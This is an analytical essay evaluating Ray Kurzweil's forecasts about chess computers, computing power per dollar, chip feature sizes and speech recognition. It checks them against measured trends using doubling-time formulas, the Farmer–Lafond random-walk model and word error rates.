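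Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to match a chess chip's work on one position. By that estimate, Deep Blue's sustained speed was equivalent to up to about eight trillion instructions a second. Kurzweil didn't expect a $1,000 computer to reach even one trillion calculations a second until 2009. IBM got far ahead of the curve for ordinary computers by building hardware that could do little besides play chess and by spending much more money. Kasparov put the machine's price at $10 million in *The Chess Master and the Computer*.

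The budget therefore affected the date as well as the trend. Hsu noted that at least one supercomputer of the same type had over 4,000 processors, and that a sponsor willing to spend enough could have had a machine more than a hundred times faster with the same chips. With a less interested sponsor, the match might have come several years later.

Speed also doesn't fully explain the victory. Deep Blue was about twice as fast in 1997 as in 1996, which should have been worth around 60 rating points by the team's planning figure. Its score against Kasparov rose from a third of the points to 58 percent, which corresponds to a gain of nearly 180 rating points. Six games are far too few to measure this well, and either result could have been partly chance. But the larger gain fits Hsu's account of the preparation. Kasparov had found and exploited weaknesses in the 1996 machine, and Hsu concluded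 that computation speed alone “apparently didn't suffice”. For the new chip, the team prioritized chess knowledge over speed. They also made the machine's weighting of different features of a position adjustable, and they adjusted it between games.

Kasparov suspected that humans had helped the machine during the match. IBM denied it, refused a rematch and closed the project. Kasparov thought he would have had good chances in 1998 with better preparation, and later results make that believable. Regan lists a 4–4 draw between the program Deep Fritz and the next champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in 2002, and a 3–3 draw between Deep Junior and Kasparov in 2003. Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 in 2006.

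These programs ran on much cheaper computers than Deep Blue, so their results don't show that the best possible machine was still only level with the best humans. They do show that the accuracy of the forecast depends heavily on its wording. A forecast that a computer would win a match against the champion came true in 1997. But in his 1992 column, Kurzweil also said it was “only a matter of a few years” before computers overtook all human play, and the evidence for that was much less clear until the mid-2000s.

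### How hard it was to predict

People had been making the same forecast for more than thirty years. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. They had almost no record to extrapolate from, since programs had only just begun to play complete games, at a beginner's level. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by defeating the best program of the day, but lost 4–0 to Deep Thought in 1989.

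By 1990 the question was much easier because computers had reached grandmaster standard. A forecaster could have estimated a date in the 1990s or soon after from a rating list alone. But Kasparov had beaten Deep Thought 2–0 in October 1989, and specialists disagreed about what would happen next.

Hans Berliner, whose team built HiTech, ran many games between versions of a program that searched to different depths. In a 1990 paper that Regan quotes, he and his colleagues concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion “in any foreseeable time”. In another paper that year, Hsu and his colleagues projected that a machine searching 14 or 15 half-moves deep, with extensions beyond 30, would reach a rating of 3400, far above any human. Murray Campbell, who later helped build Deep Blue, co-wrote both papers.

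The result fell between the two. Deep Blue searched about twelve half-moves ahead and beat the champion, but it was far too weak to support a trend line leading to 3400. Berliner's condition also matters, because the Deep Blue team added chess knowledge and Hsu thought they had needed to. Kurzweil was right to side with the people who expected most of the improvement to come from hardware, though the people building the machine were more optimistic than he was. He made a good forecast on a question that serious researchers still considered open, but it hardly required unusual foresight.

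### Why extrapolation worked for chess

Chess ratings put humans and machines on the same scale, so Kurzweil could measure both the target and the progress towards it without knowing how much computing a human brain does. Moravec tried to relate the chess result to the brain's computing power. On his scale, the winning machine had about 3 percent of human processing power, and he suggested that Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with 3 percent efficiency. But this efficiency figure came from the match result, so nobody could have used it beforehand to predict when a machine would win.

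The ratings were less exact than the straight line makes them look, because computers played few serious games against people. Regan's estimate of Deep Blue's rating, based on the quality of its moves in 1997, is 2850, plus or minus 190. At 45 points a year, that margin equals about four years in either direction. The ratings were still precise enough for Kurzweil's forecast, since he only needed to get the decade right.

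Chess programmers also had a method, minimax search, that improved whenever computers got faster. It was about forty years old in 1990, and nobody needed to replace it before 1997, so the forecast depended mostly on hardware. Later progress depended more on software. When Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, it examined about 8 million positions a second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed, and compensated by searching more selectively. Regan describes a later test in which a then-current program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program on hardware fifty times faster. By the Deep Blue team's figure, the faster hardware was worth about 340 rating points, so a decade of better programming had added more than that. A prediction of when a phone would play like a champion would have been too late if it used only the hardware trend.

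The event was equally convenient for a forecaster. One machine had to win one match, under rules that both sides had accepted, and anyone could read the score. Nobody had to buy Deep Blue or learn to use it, and the forecast stayed true after IBM shut the project down. By contrast, Kurzweil also predicted in the 1993 column that electronic books would make paper books obsolete by the end of the decade. He found that screen flicker, contrast, resolution, weight and battery life were all improving. By obsolescence he meant the start of a long decline, not the immediate disappearance of paper. But even if screens became as good as paper, readers, publishers and libraries would still have to prefer electronic books, and he had not measured their preferences.

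Kurzweil knew that search had limits too. In the 1992 column, he divided problems into three levels. A computer can analyse noughts and crosses completely. It can play chess well by looking ahead and counting pieces. Go is harder, because the useful sequences are too long to search and the program needs to judge a position by recognising patterns. For such problems he suggested neural networks, which learn from examples. He was right about the method, as AlphaGo, a program that combined neural networks with search, beat top Go players in 2016 and 2017. But he didn't give a date for Go, and he couldn't have calculated one as he did for chess, because nobody in 1992 knew how much computing such a network would need or how to train it. Understanding speech also depends on recognising patterns, but Kurzweil did give a date for a telephone that translates conversations, in the same book as the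 chess forecast.

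## Computing power, cost and size: forecasts against measurements

Kurzweil stated most of his hardware forecasts as a number of calculations per second at a given price, so anyone can check them against machines on sale. Those for 2009 did well, but his main forecast for 2019 was too high by a factor of between 11 and 11,000, depending on what counts as a calculation. He used the same method for both dates, and most of the difference in accuracy comes from the growth rate he assumed.

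### The $1,000 computer in 2009

To check his forecast that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations per second, Kurzweil added up the prices of its parts. He allowed $100 for the motherboard, up to $600 for a graphics card and $300 for everything else. Nvidia's GTX 280 card cost about $500 and had a peak speed of 0.9 trillion floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers that can have a fractional part) per second. An ATI card at about the same price reached 2 trillion, so on these figures the forecast came true on time.

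Kurzweil's forecast of a trillion calculations per second for a personal computer in 2009 came true only because he counted the graphics card. A graphics chip, or GPU, has many simple units that apply the same instruction to different pieces of data, which suits the pixels on a screen. The main processor of a good desktop in 2009 had four cores running at about 2.66 billion cycles per second, and each core could do at most eight calculations per cycle. Its maximum was therefore about 85 billion calculations per second, a twelfth of the forecast, and nearly all everyday software ran on it. Kurzweil had also correctly predicted that most computing in 2009 would still be sequential, with limited parallel processing.

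The forecast should still count as correct. Kurzweil didn't specify a type of chip, and graphics cards were an ordinary part of personal computers. Real programs seldom reach the theoretical peak speeds used here, but engineers usually compare chips by those peaks, and Kurzweil never promised more than peak speed.

### From a shortfall to a delay

Kurzweil was less accurate about supercomputers. He predicted that by 2009 they would match his figure for the human brain, which is 20 petaflops, or 20,000 teraflops. IBM's Roadrunner sustained just over one. A critic called the forecast “wildly, laughably wrong”, while Kurzweil thought it was off by a few years. Both descriptions are fair, because a large shortfall in a fast-growing quantity is a short delay. The lily-pad formula gives its length:

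delay in years = log₂(shortfall factor) × doubling time

A twentyfold shortfall is 4.3 doublings, and the fastest supercomputers were doubling in speed roughly once a year, which implies a delay of a little over four years. The real delay was about three years, since IBM's Sequoia went into service in 2012 with a peak of about 20 petaflops. It was shorter than that estimate partly because Jaguar, the fastest machine at the end of 2009, was already sustaining nearly 1.8 petaflops. Sequoia was still under construction when Kurzweil marked the forecast essentially correct in 2010, so he was relying on IBM's schedule, which IBM met.

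The formula shows why hardware forecasts often look good in retrospect. If a quantity doubles every year, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of eight is only three years late. If it doubles every ten years, the same error makes the forecast thirty years late. The formula applies only while growth continues, so it can't be used to calculate a delay for something that has stopped improving.

### The brain-sized computer of 2019

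The 1999 book predicts that in 2019 a $4,000 computing device, in 1999 dollars, will perform 20 petaflops. The blog post *How Futurists Got The Future All Wrong* notes that the book's timeline gives the price as $1,000. In a later timeline in Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy 10 petaflops in 2020, twice as much computing per dollar as the $4,000 forecast. The $4,000 version is the most lenient, so it is the fairest one to test.

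After inflation, $4,000 in 1999 was worth about $6,100 in 2019. Another blog post, *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), compared the forecast with an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and reached 11 teraflops, about 1,800 times slower than forecast. But an iMac Pro was an expensive way to buy computing power. Someone trying to fulfil the forecast would have bought graphics cards, such as Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti at $1,199. Four of them would have left about $1,300 of the $6,100 for the rest of the computer.

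How far short this machine falls depends on numerical precision. A chip can do more operations per second when it stores each number in fewer bits, which makes the numbers less exact. Scientists often need 64 bits to simulate the weather or a molecule. Graphics programs mostly use 32, and AI programs can often manage with 16 or fewer. The table compares the 2019 machine with one built from three RTX 5090 cards, which Nvidia launched in 2025 at $1,999 each. Three cards fit within the forecast's budget, which is about $8,000 in 2026 after inflation. The speeds are the peaks in Nvidia's specifications.

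| Bits per number | Four cards, 2019 (teraflops) | Shortfall in 2019 | Three cards, 2026 (teraflops) | Shortfall in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.8 | 11,000 times | 4.9 | 4,100 times |
| 32 | 57 | 350 times | 314 | 64 times |
| 16 | 455 | 44 times | 1,260 | 16 times |
| 8 | 910 | 22 times | 2,510 | 8 times |
| 4 | 1,820 | 11 times | 5,030 | 4 times |

Kurzweil didn't specify a precision. Since he was comparing computers with brains, whose cells are not very exact, 16 bits or even fewer could be defensible. A reader in 1999 would probably have assumed the 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic that computers then used. The forecast failed at all of these precisions, and as of 2026 it still hasn't come true at any of them. Nvidia advertises the newer card at twice the four-bit speed shown here, but that figure applies only when at least two of every four numbers are zero, so that the chip can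 skip them. Even then, the machine would run at half the forecast speed.

Separate data from Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, give a similar answer for 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI combines sales and prices for 24 kinds of AI chip. It multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits per operation, so that it can add up chips that work at different precisions. By the end of 2025 the average dollar bought 1.4 trillion of these bit-operations per second. Dividing by 16 and multiplying by about $7,700, the forecast's budget in that year's money, gives 0.7 petaflops, one-thirtieth of the forecast figure. At Epoch AI's current doubling time of 1.7 years, the remaining 4.9 doublings would take a little over eight years, so the forecast would come true around 2034, about fifteen years late. At 32 bits, where measured growth is slower, it would come true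 around 2040.

### What a wrong growth rate does over twenty years

Because growth compounds, a modest error in the doubling time becomes enormous over two decades.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 20 years | Total growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 | About 1,000,000 times |
| 1.5 years | 13.3 | About 10,000 times |
| 2.5 years | 8 | 256 times |

Suppose a forecaster expects a millionfold gain in twenty years because computing power per dollar seems to double every year. If it really doubles every eighteen months, the computers of that year will be about a hundred times too slow, and the target will arrive ten years late. With a doubling time of two and a half years, it will arrive thirty years late. In general:

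actual wait = forecast wait × (actual doubling time ÷ assumed doubling time)

The delay therefore grows with the length of the forecast. If doubling times were twice as long as expected, forecasts limited by hardware would take twice as long to come true. This would produce the "double time" pattern that some readers of the volunteer gradings suspected, but only for those forecasts.

Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy a trillion calculations per second in 2009 and, at the $4,000 price, 5,000 trillion in 2019. This implies 12.3 doublings in ten years, or one every ten months. With 32-bit numbers, the four-card machine performed about 14 trillion calculations per second per $1,000 of 1999 money, which is 3.8 doublings from one trillion, or one every 2.6 years. Nearly all of the error in the 2019 forecast therefore arose between 2009 and 2019.

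Kurzweil was still using a similar rate in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), where he compared a phone with the IBM computer he had shared as a student at MIT. The phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, which he counted as a billionfold gain per dollar, and he said that “we'll do it again in the next 25 years”. A billionfold gain is 30 doublings, which had taken about forty years, or sixteen months each. His forecast allowed ten months each for the next 30. At Epoch's rate, computing power per dollar would grow about 27,000-fold in 25 years.

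### Claimed and measured doubling times

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, found in *The Progress of Computing* (2001) that computing power relative to cost grew by an average of 55 percent a year between 1940 and 2001, doubling about every 1.6 years. Kurzweil had some reason to expect faster growth. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* puts the improvement in the 1980s and 1990s at tenfold every four years, or one doubling every 1.2 years, close to the one year Kurzweil gave for the same period. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues also found that the historical data were compatible with ever-shorter doubling times, though they questioned whether such growth could last.

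Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation was still falling quickly, even after allowing for new kinds of chip and for cloud computing, but that the decline had been slower since the mid-2010s. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* lists earlier estimates of 2.3 and 4.4 years for the doubling time of computing per dollar.

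*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent figures. It compiles specifications for 102 chips released between 2007 and 2025 and fits an exponential curve to each measure. The doubling times below are calculated from its growth rates per dollar, which are not adjusted for inflation.

| Measure of computing per dollar | Growth per year | Doubling time |
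|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's figure for about 2000 | 100% | 1 year |
| Nordhaus, 1940–2001 | 55% | 1.6 years |
| Nvidia datacentre chips, 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Nvidia datacentre chips, 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Nvidia datacentre chips with few 64-bit units, 64-bit | 5% | 14 years |
| Epoch AI, all AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |

None of the measured rates since 2000 is as fast as one doubling a year, partly because chip prices rose. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of chips doubled every 1.4 years, but launch prices also doubled about every five years, so speed per dollar grew more slowly than speed.

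The 16-bit trend also includes a large jump that engineers can't repeat. Nvidia added 16-bit arithmetic to its datacentre chips in 2016 and tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers at once, in 2017. Together these changes raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. Some popular estimates are higher still because they compare 16-bit operations on older chips with four-bit operations on new ones. Designers can halve the length of a number only a few times before they reach a single bit.

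Epoch's rate is uncertain because it covers only three years, and its 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36 to 66 percent a year. Growth was close to zero until mid-2024, then rose to roughly a doubling a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's newest generation of chips. Epoch also compares Nvidia's GB300 with its P100 of 2016. The GB300 costs 5.5 times as much after inflation but is roughly 200 times as fast, so it provides 37 times as much computing per dollar. That is about 5.2 doublings in nine years, a rate close to the three-year average.

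### Smaller parts

Kurzweil forecast the size of components in the same way. In the *Information Technology Symposium*, he said that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per linear dimension per decade. A part that shrinks this much in both length and width takes up about 1/31 of the area, so a chip can hold about 31 times as many. That is almost exactly five doublings in ten years, so his rate for size is Moore's law expressed in different units.

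Applied to the 180-nanometre chips of 1999, Kurzweil's rate of shrinkage gives 32 nanometres in 2009 and about 6 in 2019. The 2009 figure was very accurate. Intel began making chips that year with a process it called 32-nanometre, and Kurzweil pointed out in 2010 that the newest chips had features of around 30 nanometres.

The second figure matches the names of chip processes but not their physical dimensions. The most advanced chips on sale in 2019 used processes called “7 nanometre”, and the “5 nanometre” generation followed in 2020. In the 1990s the number in the name had roughly described a real dimension, such as half the distance between neighbouring wires, but by 2019 it no longer did. On a typical 7-nanometre chip, even the most closely packed wires were about 40 nanometres apart from centre to centre, so under the old convention the process would have had a name closer to “20 nanometre”.

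Manufacturers still followed the old sequence of names. Each generation's number was traditionally about 0.7 times the last (180, 130, 90, 65, 45, 32), because multiplying both sides of a square by 0.7 halves its area. Later generations did fit more transistors on a chip, partly because engineers stood the transistors' channels on edge and rearranged the circuits, but the numbers in the names fell faster than the distances on the chip. A forecast of the name was therefore almost certain to succeed as long as the industry kept introducing new generations on time. As a forecast of wire spacing, 6 nanometres was too small by a factor of more than three, or about seven years of shrinkage at Kurzweil's own rate.

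Kurzweil also predicted that portable computers would be dramatically lighter and thinner by 2009. A typical laptop of the late 1990s, the IBM ThinkPad 380, weighed 7.1 pounds and ran at 150 megahertz. The laptop he used for comparison in 2010 weighed 2.4 pounds and ran at 2.6 gigahertz.

### Circuits and places that Kurzweil got wrong

Several hardware forecasts failed even though computers were getting cheaper and smaller. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes (tiny tubes of carbon atoms) to be a common form of computing circuit by 2019. That year a team at MIT built a working processor with more than 14,000 nanotube transistors, but commercial processors used silicon and had billions of transistors.

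He did better with three-dimensional chips in general. He predicted that they would be in common use by 2009, with a transition under way from single-layer chips, and marked this correct because manufacturers already stacked layers in camera sensors and some other components. But he also cited an analysts' forecast that chips with vertical connections through the silicon would make up only 6 percent of the market by 2015, which suggests a slow transition. Stacking did become important some years later than he predicted, in memory before processors. Nvidia has used stacked memory in datacentre chips since 2016, and Del Sozzo and colleagues credit it with a sharp rise in how fast data can reach the processor.

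Kurzweil's other clear miss was his prediction that computers in 2019 would be largely invisible, embedded in “walls, tables, chairs, desks, clothing, jewelry, and bodies”. Manufacturers put chips in watches, thermostats and cars, but most people still did their computing on a phone or a laptop. The chips were small enough by then, but a visible computer also needs a screen large enough to read and a battery that lasts the day, and neither shrinks as fast as transistors do.

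### Why anyone can extend such a curve

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested whether past cost trends predict later costs. They started with cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, chemicals, solar panels and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They then forecast costs after a past date using only the earlier records, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

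Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a steady amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

The forecast takes the latest cost and continues the average past change. A drawn trend line implies that costs will return to it after a bad year. In a random walk they don't return, because each shock changes the starting point for all later years. A forecaster also never knows the true drift and has to estimate it from a limited number of years. With both sources of error, the expected squared error is:

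squared error ÷ variance of a yearly shock = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

Here h is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used in the estimate. The h inside the brackets comes from accumulating shocks, and h²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, which is the larger term once h exceeds m. For a twenty-year forecast, the right-hand side is 200 with five past changes and about 52 with sixteen. The typical error is the square root of that value, so it falls by about half.

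Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years, most of them overlapping, each based on only six years of data. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. This seems to be because good and bad years tend to come in runs, and a version of the model that allows for this fitted well. At the longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though these tests used fewer technologies.

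The next table applies the fuller formula to four of the technologies, using all available years of data. A "typical error" is one standard deviation, so roughly a third of forecasts should miss by more.

| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | Typical error after 10 years | The same error as a delay | Typical delay after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 3 times | 2 years | 4 years |
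| Computer memory (DRAM) | 36% | 6 times | 4 years | 6 years |
| Hard disks | 44% | 5 times | 3 years | 5 years |
| Solar panels | 10% | 2 times | 7 years | 12 years |

Forecasts of transistor costs are likely to have larger errors in cost than forecasts of solar panel costs, but smaller errors in timing. Computing costs are volatile, but they fall so fast that a few years of progress make up for a large error in the predicted cost. Kurzweil's preference for forecasting computing and giving dates therefore helped him.

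The table shows that being three years late with the supercomputer is an ordinary error for a ten-year forecast. But with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, the $4,000 computer will probably be fifteen to twenty years late. That is several times the typical error for computer parts, and is unlikely to be bad luck with a noisy trend. The random walk continues the average past rate, whereas Kurzweil assumed that the rate would keep rising. Doubling every year would have given only a thousandfold gain between 2009 and 2019 instead of his 5,000-fold, and even that would have been about seventy times too high.

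### What keeps the trend going

Farmer and Lafond's test doesn't explain why costs fall steadily. One explanation is Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright, who in 1936 related costs to experience in production:

cost = constant × (total units ever made)^(−b)

Under this law, every doubling of total production cuts the cost by the same percentage. If that cut is 20 percent and total production doubles every year, costs fall by 20 percent a year, the same kind of steady exponential decline that Moore's law describes. If total production doubles every three years, costs fall by only 7 percent a year. Farmer and Lafond report that in an earlier comparison, led by Béla Nagy, the two laws forecast about equally well. They are hard to tell apart because production of most of these technologies also grew exponentially.

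If Wright's law explains the fall in computing costs, even hardware forecasts depend on demand, because people have to buy earlier chips before later ones can become cheap. But the customers can change over time. Gamers paid for much of the early development of graphics chips, which scientists and AI companies later used for other work. Forecasts of computing per dollar therefore require a growing market for some kind of chip, rather than for one particular use, as a forecast about dictation does.

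Deliberate planning also helped. From the early 1990s, American chip makers published a joint roadmap that set target component sizes for future years and identified the problems engineers had to solve first. It later became international and continued until 2016. Chip makers depend on other firms for machines, chemicals and design software, so a shared schedule helps everyone. Each company also had to assume that its rivals would meet the target. Some of the trend's regularity therefore came from people who knew the trend and worked to keep it going. Kurzweil was partly forecasting that a well-funded industry would carry out its plans, while nobody had a comparable roadmap for moving people away from typing.

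Engineers had many ways to raise calculations per dollar, so a forecaster who looked only at that figure didn't need to know which would work. They could make transistors smaller, run them faster, put more cores on a chip, build units for one kind of arithmetic, use numbers with fewer bits or join several pieces of silicon. When clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s, parallel chips accounted for much of the later growth.

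Progress per dollar also varied by task, and that variation is lost in a single total. Simulating the climate and training a language model, for example, would show quite different gains for the same money. On Nvidia's datacentre chips, 16-bit speed per dollar grew by 41 percent a year, but the speed of moving data to and from memory, per dollar, grew by only about 5 to 8 percent. Programs that mostly wait for data therefore gained much less than the 16-bit figure suggests. Makers of AI chips also gave up 64-bit performance to make room for shorter numbers, and Nvidia's best chip of 2025 has very few 64-bit units.

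### The argument about Kurzweil's curves

Critics questioned the curves well before 2019. In 2002 Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish technology researcher, argued that Moore's law had seemed to keep holding partly because people changed what it measured, switching between component counts, speed and cost as it suited them. He examined Kurzweil's curve in 2003. Kurzweil answers this kind of criticism by saying that his own law is about price-performance and doesn't depend on Moore's.

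That answer is reasonable, but price-performance has a similar problem, as the different precisions show. Nordhaus's data also disagree with Kurzweil about the early decades. Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) puts the total gain since manual calculation at between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times, depending on the standard, with a major break in the trend around the Second World War. His 2001 paper estimated that efficiency improved only about tenfold in the century before the war. Kurzweil's doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 would be a gain of about 10,000 times. Nordhaus's account looks more like slow progress followed by the arrival of electronics than like one law at work since the 1890 census.

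Theodore Modis, a physicist who uses S-curves to make forecasts, objected in 2006 that Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. The two are very hard to tell apart at first. A quantity that follows the standard S-curve is 1 percent below the matching exponential when it reaches 1 percent of its ceiling, 10 percent below at 10 percent, and 50 percent below at 50 percent. A forecaster with only early data can fit either curve, but the two give very different forecasts for later years. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), a review of 25 studies, likewise notes that extrapolation succeeds only if the forecaster selects a suitable curve.

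Kurzweil replies that a new technique takes over when progress in the old one levels off. The move from ordinary processors to graphics chips is good evidence for this, since it kept computing per dollar growing when a forecast based on clock speed would have failed badly. But Kurzweil's forecast also required the doubling time to keep getting shorter, and it has become longer since about 2000, because a new technique can arrive on time and still improve more slowly than the one before it. Modis would need to say where the ceiling is, and the growth that Epoch measured up to the end of 2025 shows little sign of one.

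## Speech: dictation, translation and talking to computers

Kurzweil had run a speech recognition company since 1982, so he knew more about this technology than about most of the others in his forecasts. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he argued that the methods for recognising continuous speech, in which people talk without pausing between words, largely existed already but needed faster machines. In passages he reprinted in 2010, he predicted that computers “will type our letters and reports” and that a school computer that understands spoken language would become available around the end of the century.

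This was a reasonable view in 1990. In the late 1980s Kai-Fu Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had built Sphinx, a program that recognised continuous speech from speakers it had not been trained on. With a vocabulary of 997 words, it got 96 percent of words right when a simple grammar limited which word could come next, but only 71 percent when any word could follow any other. An optimist could conclude that the method worked and needed a bigger computer, although ordinary speech is much closer to the harder test.

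### A telephone made of three parts

In his 1990 book, Kurzweil also forecast a telephone that translates conversations. Such a telephone needs speech recognition to turn the caller's words into text, machine translation to put the text into another language, and speech synthesis to read the result aloud. He expected these telephones to appear early in the 2000s and to be widely used by 2010.

A product like this can't arrive before its slowest part:

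date of the product = latest of (recognition, translation, synthesis)

A forecaster can therefore easily predict the telephone too early, even with sensible dates for each part. Suppose each of the three parts has an even chance of being ready by 2003, and their delays are unrelated. The chance that all three are ready by then is one in eight. If the uncertainty about each part's date is a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years, the telephone doesn't have an even chance of being ready until about 2007. The delay is shorter if the parts depend on the same thing, such as computing power, because they then tend to arrive together.

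Errors also accumulate from one step to the next. If the speech recogniser gets 80 percent of sentences right and the translator gets 80 percent of those right, only 64 percent reach the listener without an error.

Speech synthesis came first, and Kurzweil's own reading machine for blind people was already speaking aloud in 1976. Speech recognition improved sharply after 2010, and translation came last. In 2016 Google replaced its older statistical system with a neural network, and reported that this cut translation errors by an average of 60 percent on several major language pairs. A telephone that could translate between many languages therefore did not become practical until about then, more than ten years after the date Kurzweil predicted.

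The same reasoning applies when one of the parts is a person's willingness to use the product. Dictation needs an accurate recogniser, a decent microphone, a reasonably quiet room and someone who would rather speak than type. Kurzweil's chess forecast, by contrast, needed only one machine that could win a match to come true.

### The 1999 forecasts and the phone apps

By 1999 Kurzweil was predicting not only that machines would recognise speech but that people would rely on them to do so. He expected that by 2009 people would dictate most text, and that spoken interfaces would be ubiquitous for routine purchases and enquiries. These interfaces would often have animated faces, so booking a table would resemble a video call with a simulated person. For 2019 he forecast that keyboards would be rare and people would interact with computers mostly through gestures and spoken conversation. They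 would also routinely use translating machines when talking to each other, and some would be starting to have relationships with automated personalities as companions, teachers and lovers.

In his self-assessment, Kurzweil relied heavily on apps from the last months of 2009. He wrote that in November, large-vocabulary dictation on a mobile phone had still seemed far off to many people. A month later, Dragon Dictation was one of the most popular free iPhone apps. Jibbigo, which translated between spoken Spanish and English, came out in October, and its Japanese version reached number one in Japan within days of launching there.

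These apps are good evidence of capability, but app charts mostly reflect recent downloads. Someone who installs a free dictation app, tries it twice and goes back to typing counts as much as someone who dictates every message. Kurzweil conceded that dictation did not yet produce the majority of text. His verdicts on translation are less consistent. He gave full marks to a forecast about listening machines that translate but not to a nearly identical one about translating telephones, although he cited Jibbigo for both.

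Kurzweil attributed the delay to phones, which had lacked the computing power for dictation or a good enough connection to servers that could do it. That may be right about phones, but desktop computers had been fast enough for continuous dictation since the late 1990s, and their owners still typed. Processor speed alone can't explain the ten-year delay on desktops.

Kurzweil explained the lack of live captions for deaf people differently. He wrote that the technology existed but that Nuance, the company behind Dragon, had not yet targeted that market. This explanation, based on adoption rather than technical limits, is only partly convincing, because software that takes dictation from one careful speaker with a headset may do badly on a conversation across a dinner table.

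### Counting wrong words

Researchers measure a recogniser's accuracy by its word error rate. They compare its output with a correct transcript and count the smallest number of changes that separates the two:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the correct transcript

Suppose someone says “I can not meet you at the station on Friday” and the computer types “I can meet you at a station on on Friday”. It has dropped “not”, replaced “the” with “a” and added an extra “on”. Three errors in ten words make a word error rate of 30 percent. The formula counts all three equally, although dropping “not” reverses the meaning and the other two errors are trivial.

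A small error rate can still spoil many sentences. If errors were independent, a recogniser that got 5 percent of words wrong would transcribe a fifteen-word sentence perfectly only 46 percent of the time. That figure would be about 86 percent at a 1 percent error rate and less than 4 percent at a 20 percent rate. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult passages, so somewhat more sentences are entirely correct, but users still have to read everything to find the mistakes.

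### Why accuracy stalled

The recognisers of the 1990s and 2000s mostly used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that treats speech as a sequence of hidden states, each corresponding to part of a sound. The program cuts the recording into slices of about a hundredth of a second and estimates how well each slice fits each possible sound. It also has a table of how often words follow one another. It then searches for the sentence with the highest combined score:

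score = fit between sentence and sound × likelihood of the wording

These programs judged the fit by describing each sound as a mixture of bell curves around its typical acoustic values. That worked well for careful speech and less well for people who mumbled, interrupted each other or ran their words together. On Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations between strangers, error rates fell quickly during the 1990s and much more slowly in the 2000s.

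From about 2010, researchers replaced the bell curves with deep neural networks, which have many layers. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, from four research groups that had tried this separately, published a comparison of the old and new methods. The table gives their results on one Switchboard test, followed by Microsoft's 2016 results on the same test.

| Recogniser | Hours of training speech | Word error rate |
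|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve method | 309 | 23.6% |
| Bell-curve method, more data | 2,000 | 17.1% |
| Deep neural network | 309 | 16.1% |
| Microsoft's combined networks, 2016 | 2,000 | 5.9% |
| Professional transcribers, measured by Microsoft | – | 5.9% |

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 software would be far more accurate than human transcriptionists. On this test, software matched them in 2016, seven years later.

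### Computing power, data or method

The two recognisers trained on the same 309 hours of speech best show the new method's contribution. The one using the new method made about a third fewer errors, and the older method needed more than six times as much speech to come close to that result.

More training data also greatly reduced errors. In 2015 the Chinese company Baidu trained its recogniser Deep Speech 2 on different amounts of speech and found that every tenfold increase cut the error rate by about 40 percent. If the same rule held for Switchboard, going from 309 to 2,000 hours would have cut the neural network's error rate from 16.1 to about 10.6 percent. On that rough estimate, measured in proportional cuts, the switch to neural networks accounts for a little over a quarter of the total improvement from 23.6 to 5.9 percent, extra data for about 30 percent, and later network designs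 and better models of wording for the rest.

Computing power has no separate share because all of these improvements needed it. Baidu reported that training one of its models took tens of billions of billions of calculations, or three to six weeks on a single graphics chip. A personal computer from around 2000, doing perhaps a billion calculations a second, would have needed more than 600 years to do 20 billion billion of them. Kurzweil was right that speech recognition needed faster machines.

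He was only partly right that the methods already existed. Researchers including Alex Waibel, who later founded the company that made Jibbigo, had tried neural networks on speech in the late 1980s. Hinton and colleagues noted that neither the hardware nor the training methods of the time could handle networks with many layers and large amounts of data. But the methods that companies sold in the 1990s would not have reached human-level accuracy just by running on faster chips. The Switchboard results mostly support Branwen's doubts about extrapolating from those methods, which he raised in his comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*.

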